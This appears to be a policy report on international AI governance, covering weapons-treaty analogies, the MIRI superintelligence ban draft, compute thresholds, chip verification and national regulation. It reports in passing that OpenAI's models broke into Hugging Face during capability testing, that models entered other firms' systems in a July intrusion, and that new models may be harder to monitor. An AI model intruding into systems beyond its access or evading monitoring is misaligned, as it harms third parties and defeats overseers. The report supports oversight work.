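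The August session ended with only a short procedural report, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes. Trade was among the hardest subjects. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

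Even a successful outcome would not create inspections. Delegates agree that the 2027 conference should set up another working group, this time on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute in February about what that group should discuss. The United States wanted it to cover only the basic ban and the duty to destroy weapons, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise to share peaceful technology. The working group's chair has warned that some measures may have to wait until 2032 unless members can act on them at the 2027 conference.

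In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges members to use the political opening and worry less about the details of the plan. AI could help analysts compare declarations with trade records and scientific papers, but it cannot give inspectors access to a locked laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* also points out that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to.

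### What an AI treaty could borrow

Both conventions rely on national law to reach companies and individuals. An AI treaty could likewise require each member, for example, to license large training runs and prosecute developers who train without a licence. The OPCW's figures suggest that many countries would take decades to pass complete laws. These delays would matter less for the training of frontier models, which happens in few places, than for the misuse of open-weight models, which can happen almost anywhere.

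The chemical convention also gives countries a commercial reason to join. Since 2000, it has generally barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies helped negotiate the convention and urged the Senate to approve it in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports if the United States stayed out. An AI treaty could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. The threat would be weaker against a country that could make good chips itself.

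Chemical companies accept inspectors partly because the OPCW has strict rules for protecting what they learn. The OPCW's deputy head says in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that intrusive verification depends on those rules. AI companies have more to lose from a leak because someone who copies a model's parameters has the whole product, whereas an inspector who learns a chemical company's trade secret still does not have its plant.

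An AI treaty would also need faster updates. After the Salisbury attack, it took 27 months for OPCW members to add Novichoks to Schedule 1 and for the change to take effect. If the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, it falls by about 90 per cent in 27 months. A fixed compute threshold would then miss many models as capable as those it originally covered. A broad ban based on purpose could cover new dangers in the meantime, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban does for unlisted chemicals, but inspectors would still need a current list of what to check.

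### Harm without a weapon

The conventions already apply to some misuse of AI. A person who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits a crime in any country that has implemented Article VII of the chemical convention, just as someone who used a textbook would. The convention also forbids helping anyone to make such weapons, but the American law that implements it punishes only those who act knowingly. A developer that was merely careless about what users could learn from its chatbot would probably not be guilty.

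A ban defined by purpose is even less useful when nobody intends harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them for dangerous abilities, and any sensible AI treaty would permit such tests. Rules to prevent unintended harm have to specify how carefully developers must work, whatever their purpose.

Governments also gave up less when they banned these weapons than they would by banning frontier AI. Many generals doubted that germs were useful in war, and chemical companies could keep selling nearly all their products. A general ban on powerful AI models would deprive countries of medicines, income and military advantages. The success of the weapons bans is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept such a ban. It is stronger evidence that they would accept a narrow ban, such as one on models built to design weapons.

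Laboratory accidents are a better guide to unintended harm. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, escaped from a site in Pirbright, England, where a research institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus legally. Investigators blamed leaking drains, and the disease reached eight farms. The Biological Weapons Convention did not help, because nobody was making a weapon. British licensing rules covered the site, but the ministry that issued the licences was also one of the institute's main customers. After an official review recommended an independent inspector, Britain's workplace safety regulator took over inspections. If the virus had been one that spreads between people, other countries would have depended on how well Britain inspected its laboratories.

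## Proposed international agreements on AI

By early December 2026, no treaty limited the training of frontier models or let foreign inspectors into an AI laboratory. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, but governments have mostly just called for one in signed statements.

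### A ban led by the United States and China

One of the strictest draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It proposes stopping all work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

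Each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from building it. Nobody knows how large a training run that would take, so the treaty would set low limits on the size of runs. It would treat any unauthorised run above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
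| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for training compute and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models.

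If an agreement limited only computation, better algorithms would soon undermine it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Democracies may find this ban harder to accept than the limits on chips, since it would make some ordinary computer science illegal.

The proposed treaty would bind governments, which would then have to bind companies and researchers through their own laws. Any country could join, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the head of a technical body and could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head, acting alone, could change the treaty's limits for 30 days. This would be much faster than the process at the chemical weapons agency, whose members took 27 months to add Novichoks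 to its list of controlled chemicals.

Members would check compliance by tracking new chips from the factory and searching for existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. Members would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

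The draft has a weakness in its rules for inspecting suspicious sites. The Executive Council must approve these challenge inspections, and its decisions to act require consensus. On that wording, China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each power's own satellites and spies to make up for this weakness.

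If a member broke the rules, the others would begin with a dispute procedure and then use diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means, wording broad enough to include sabotage or a military attack. The same measures could apply to countries that stay out, and members would also refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it. The UN Charter would still forbid an attack on such a country except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

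*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed the basic idea before this draft did, combining principles from the nuclear and chemical treaties in a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for a ban, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### When mutual restraint is rational

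Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They present a proposal in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026). Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other holds back.

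Suppose a government gives each possible outcome a value, with higher numbers being better:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint in this model because the winner might lose control of what it built. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. Inspections therefore have to raise each country's confidence that the other will hold back above two-thirds, rather than to certainty.

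If the government instead values racing alone at 5, it does better by racing whatever the other country does. Proof of the other's restraint will then not persuade it to stop, and only a penalty or a reward could. A leader who expects superintelligence to obey whoever builds it will probably value racing alone above 4, while one who shares the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's fears will value it far below 4. People therefore disagree about treaties partly because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is to its own makers.

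### What governments have proposed

Governments have so far proposed much weaker measures than a ban. The membership figures below for the call led by Finland and Norway come from Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and those for the Paris Call come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Initiative | Who has joined | What binds them |
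|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call, September 2026 | 26 countries by 25 September, without the United States or China | Nothing |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Nobody yet | Nothing; still a proposal |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, without the United States, China, Google or Meta | Voluntary promises |
| Britain and Norway's joint statement, November 2026 | Two countries | Nothing; a memorandum is to follow |
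| UN framework | The Secretary-General has asked all members to develop it | Nothing yet |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carried the names of leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission when it was first published. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release by outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution could become the basis of a monitoring system, but nobody has created one.

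Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate AI models before companies release them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Every year, the financial board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. It cannot give orders to those banks, but national regulators use their own laws to make them hold more capital. An AI board could name the riskiest models and leave enforcement to its members. But to test models itself, it would need far more technical staff and access than the financial board has.

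Solomon raised the idea with G7 and G20 governments in September. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 December he was still calling for a board to be set up quickly. According to Uuk, the open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act also asked them to support the board.

The Paris Call is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Shared warnings might have helped Hugging Face, which announced the July intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. But the promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate", there are no deadlines, and two of the companies whose models entered other firms' systems did not sign.

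In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as his suggested starting points. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries also need common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and that companies themselves must be held accountable. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss the subject, but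 neither can order a company to do anything.

Many poorer countries care at least as much about getting access to AI as about its risks. The Barbados summit asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for countries to share. China appealed to the same interest in July 2025 when it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could otherwise be limited to a few countries and companies. The proposal included no restrictions on training AI models. An agreement could offer chips in return for inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers nuclear technology, but neither China nor the summit has proposed this yet.

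Two countries can reach an agreement faster than a large group can. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to seek closer cooperation on testing models between Britain's AI Security Institute and Norway's national AI hub, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most leading developers are based outside these countries, so the results will depend partly on whether foreign companies give these countries' testers access to their models.

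### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

A chip register needs no new technology. Manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, and owners would report every later sale or move. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a sample. If a country declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, an inspector who asked to see 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing.

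Sampling chips from the register cannot reveal chips that were never registered. About 80 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would exceed the strict limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in a year. They would fit in ten servers and draw about 110 kilowatts, too little to stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. According to the middle estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China in 2024 to build 1,750 such clusters.

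A training run just above the limit is less worrying, because it would produce a model weaker than many that people already use. To reach California's threshold in a year, a secret project would need about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts of power, which intelligence agencies would be much more likely to notice. The low limit gives inspectors a margin of safety, but better algorithms would shrink that margin every year if the research ban failed.

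Inspectors must also learn what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
2. The owner keeps the data and code from the training run.
3. Inspectors choose some of the chips and repeat small parts of the run, to see whether the owner's account produces the saved records.

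The inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run, but chips would need secure software or hardware that their owners cannot alter. Scher and colleagues want members to develop these mechanisms. They note that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and that an owner could refuse to install the necessary update. For now, a reliable check requires people inside the data centre.

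Regulators can also place people inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every working nuclear power plant, and reassigns them after some years so that they do not become too close to the staff. An evaluator based at an AI company could read test logs, talk to engineers and learn about internal models before release. A government could already require this by law. Sending a Chinese evaluator to OpenAI, or an American one to DeepSeek, would be much harder, because each government would suspect the visitor of stealing secrets.

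Incident reporting is the easiest measure to start with. Several laws already require it, and a treaty could make governments share the reports they receive. But the quality of these reports depends on how honest companies are and how well they monitor their own systems. OpenAI could not have reported the July intrusion on the day it began, because the company did not yet know about it.

### Checking models in use

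Most proposed treaties focus on training, but a model can also become more capable by using more computation to answer. *Beyond Training* gives an example in which making many attempts or reasoning for longer reduces the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24, the amount the superintelligence draft would still allow.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. A national regulator can require a provider to use these tools, then search its offices or fine it if it lies. A treaty adds a shared authority that certifies providers for all members, which no single country can create. If an accredited laboratory in Canada confirmed that a company was running the model it had tested, regulators in Kenya or Germany could rely on the certificate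 without repeating the work.

However, none of the 20 methods is adequate against a technically advanced government that runs the model itself. This matters more for a treaty than for a domestic law, because a domestic regulator mainly supervises companies, while treaty verification must also detect cheating by the governments that signed. The methods therefore support an agreement on commercial AI much better than one on military AI.

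Some of the existing tools may also be becoming less effective. One of the 20 methods is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

### Reasons governments may refuse

American opposition is the most immediate obstacle. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's dangers need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). At the UN in September, the United States rejected calls for regulation while 20 countries asked for more oversight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A treaty would need the president's support and two-thirds of the Senate's votes, so 34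 senators could block it. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

American voters are less hostile to a slowdown than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. People who want slower development may still not accept Chinese inspectors in Texas. According to Uuk, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but has said this will take time.

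Distrust between the United States and China would outlast any one president. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the American defence think tank NIPP, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg expect cheating like Germany's after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War. They also think arms control is the wrong tool because AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted and capped like missiles.

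Although nobody can count the uses of a trained model, inspectors can count the chips needed to train one. The objection based on China's position was also weaker by the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. A lead that small may be worth giving up for a reliable agreement, but a government that cheated could also take the lead quickly, so the agreement would have to be very reliable.

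Secret projects are the main threat to that reliability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines a plan in which the United States and China would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The plan depends on each country knowing how far the other has progressed, which is hard to judge from chips and data centres. A new training method might give a country a large advantage without any new data centres. A treaty has the same difficulty, although its inspectors could at least question researchers and examine training records.

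Governments have sometimes dealt with such problems by agreeing only on what they could check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests came down to the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries and Britain gave up on banning underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from abroad without inspectors. They agreed on the text in less than two weeks.

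The partial ban shows that negotiations can be fast when leaders want a result and the rule is easy to check. But the two powers continued testing underground for decades. Similarly, an AI treaty that covered only very large data centres might be quick to negotiate but push dangerous work into smaller ones.

A treaty could also concentrate power. The superintelligence draft would give two governments control over a critically important technology and would let states track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it smaller than the risk without a treaty, when perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but those who doubt it will see the draft as imposing real surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

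### The case for acting nationally first

A government that cannot get a treaty can still regulate its own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but outlines an American law for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

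These proposals would fill several gaps in existing American law. Neither California nor New York can stop a training run, and their laws leave most testing to the companies. The waiting period targets internal deployment because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model to build a more dangerous one before anyone outside the company had examined either.

National law also has practical advantages. American courts can already enforce orders against most of the leading developers, and American evaluators could start work without an agreement with China. The government can also act quickly, and no international organisation has done anything comparable to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Those controls led to the models going offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

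A country that regulates first can make a treaty easier to reach. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 it helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs internationally. By then American companies had some experience with substitutes and wanted their competitors to face the same rules. American AI developers that already had evaluators in their offices might support a treaty for a similar reason, and their government would know which checks worked.

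Competition is the main difficulty. If a company could build a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine. The company would lose three months with each new model, roughly the lead Raschka measured. American companies' lead may be longer than that, because they hold stronger unreleased models, and chip controls could extend it. But if a law works only while rivals are well behind, lawmakers may abandon it when they learn that those rivals have caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

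Some critics distrust the plan because of who proposed it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Costly safety duties could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but Congress could reduce that risk by applying the heaviest duties only to the most powerful models. AI executives are also divided, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that some linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

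### Clubs of countries with matching laws

A club of countries with matching rules would be a middle option between one country's law and a worldwide treaty. Each member would pass its own law, for example requiring outside tests before an AI system is released. Members would accept one another's test results and block access to their markets or chips for developers from countries without such a law.

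An international agreement can hold together by penalising countries that stay out. William Nordhaus modelled this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, countries facing no penalty left emissions cuts to others, and almost none made them. With even a modest tariff on imports from non-members, most countries found it cheaper to join. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly stopped importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. That success owed much to substitutes that made CFCs fairly cheap to give up, whereas a country asked to slow development of its best AI models has no substitute for them.

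The strength of an AI club would depend on who joined. If the United States joined, the club could add a safety condition to the existing licences for Nvidia chips. A data-centre operator in Malaysia might then have to show that its customers test their models, in addition to showing where they are headquartered. The European Union could contribute its market and its power to withdraw models from sale. China would be the hardest country to influence from outside, because it has a large market of its own and is developing its own chips.

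Without the United States, the club would have less bargaining power. Its members would still have some influence over American developers, who need advanced chips, data centres and the European market. The Netherlands, which signed the call led by Finland and Norway, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed, host large data centres. Using this influence against the United States would be risky, since Washington could respond with tariffs or restrict the supply of chips. Members could begin more safely by agreeing on tests and accepting each other's results, and leave penalties until the United States was willing to join.
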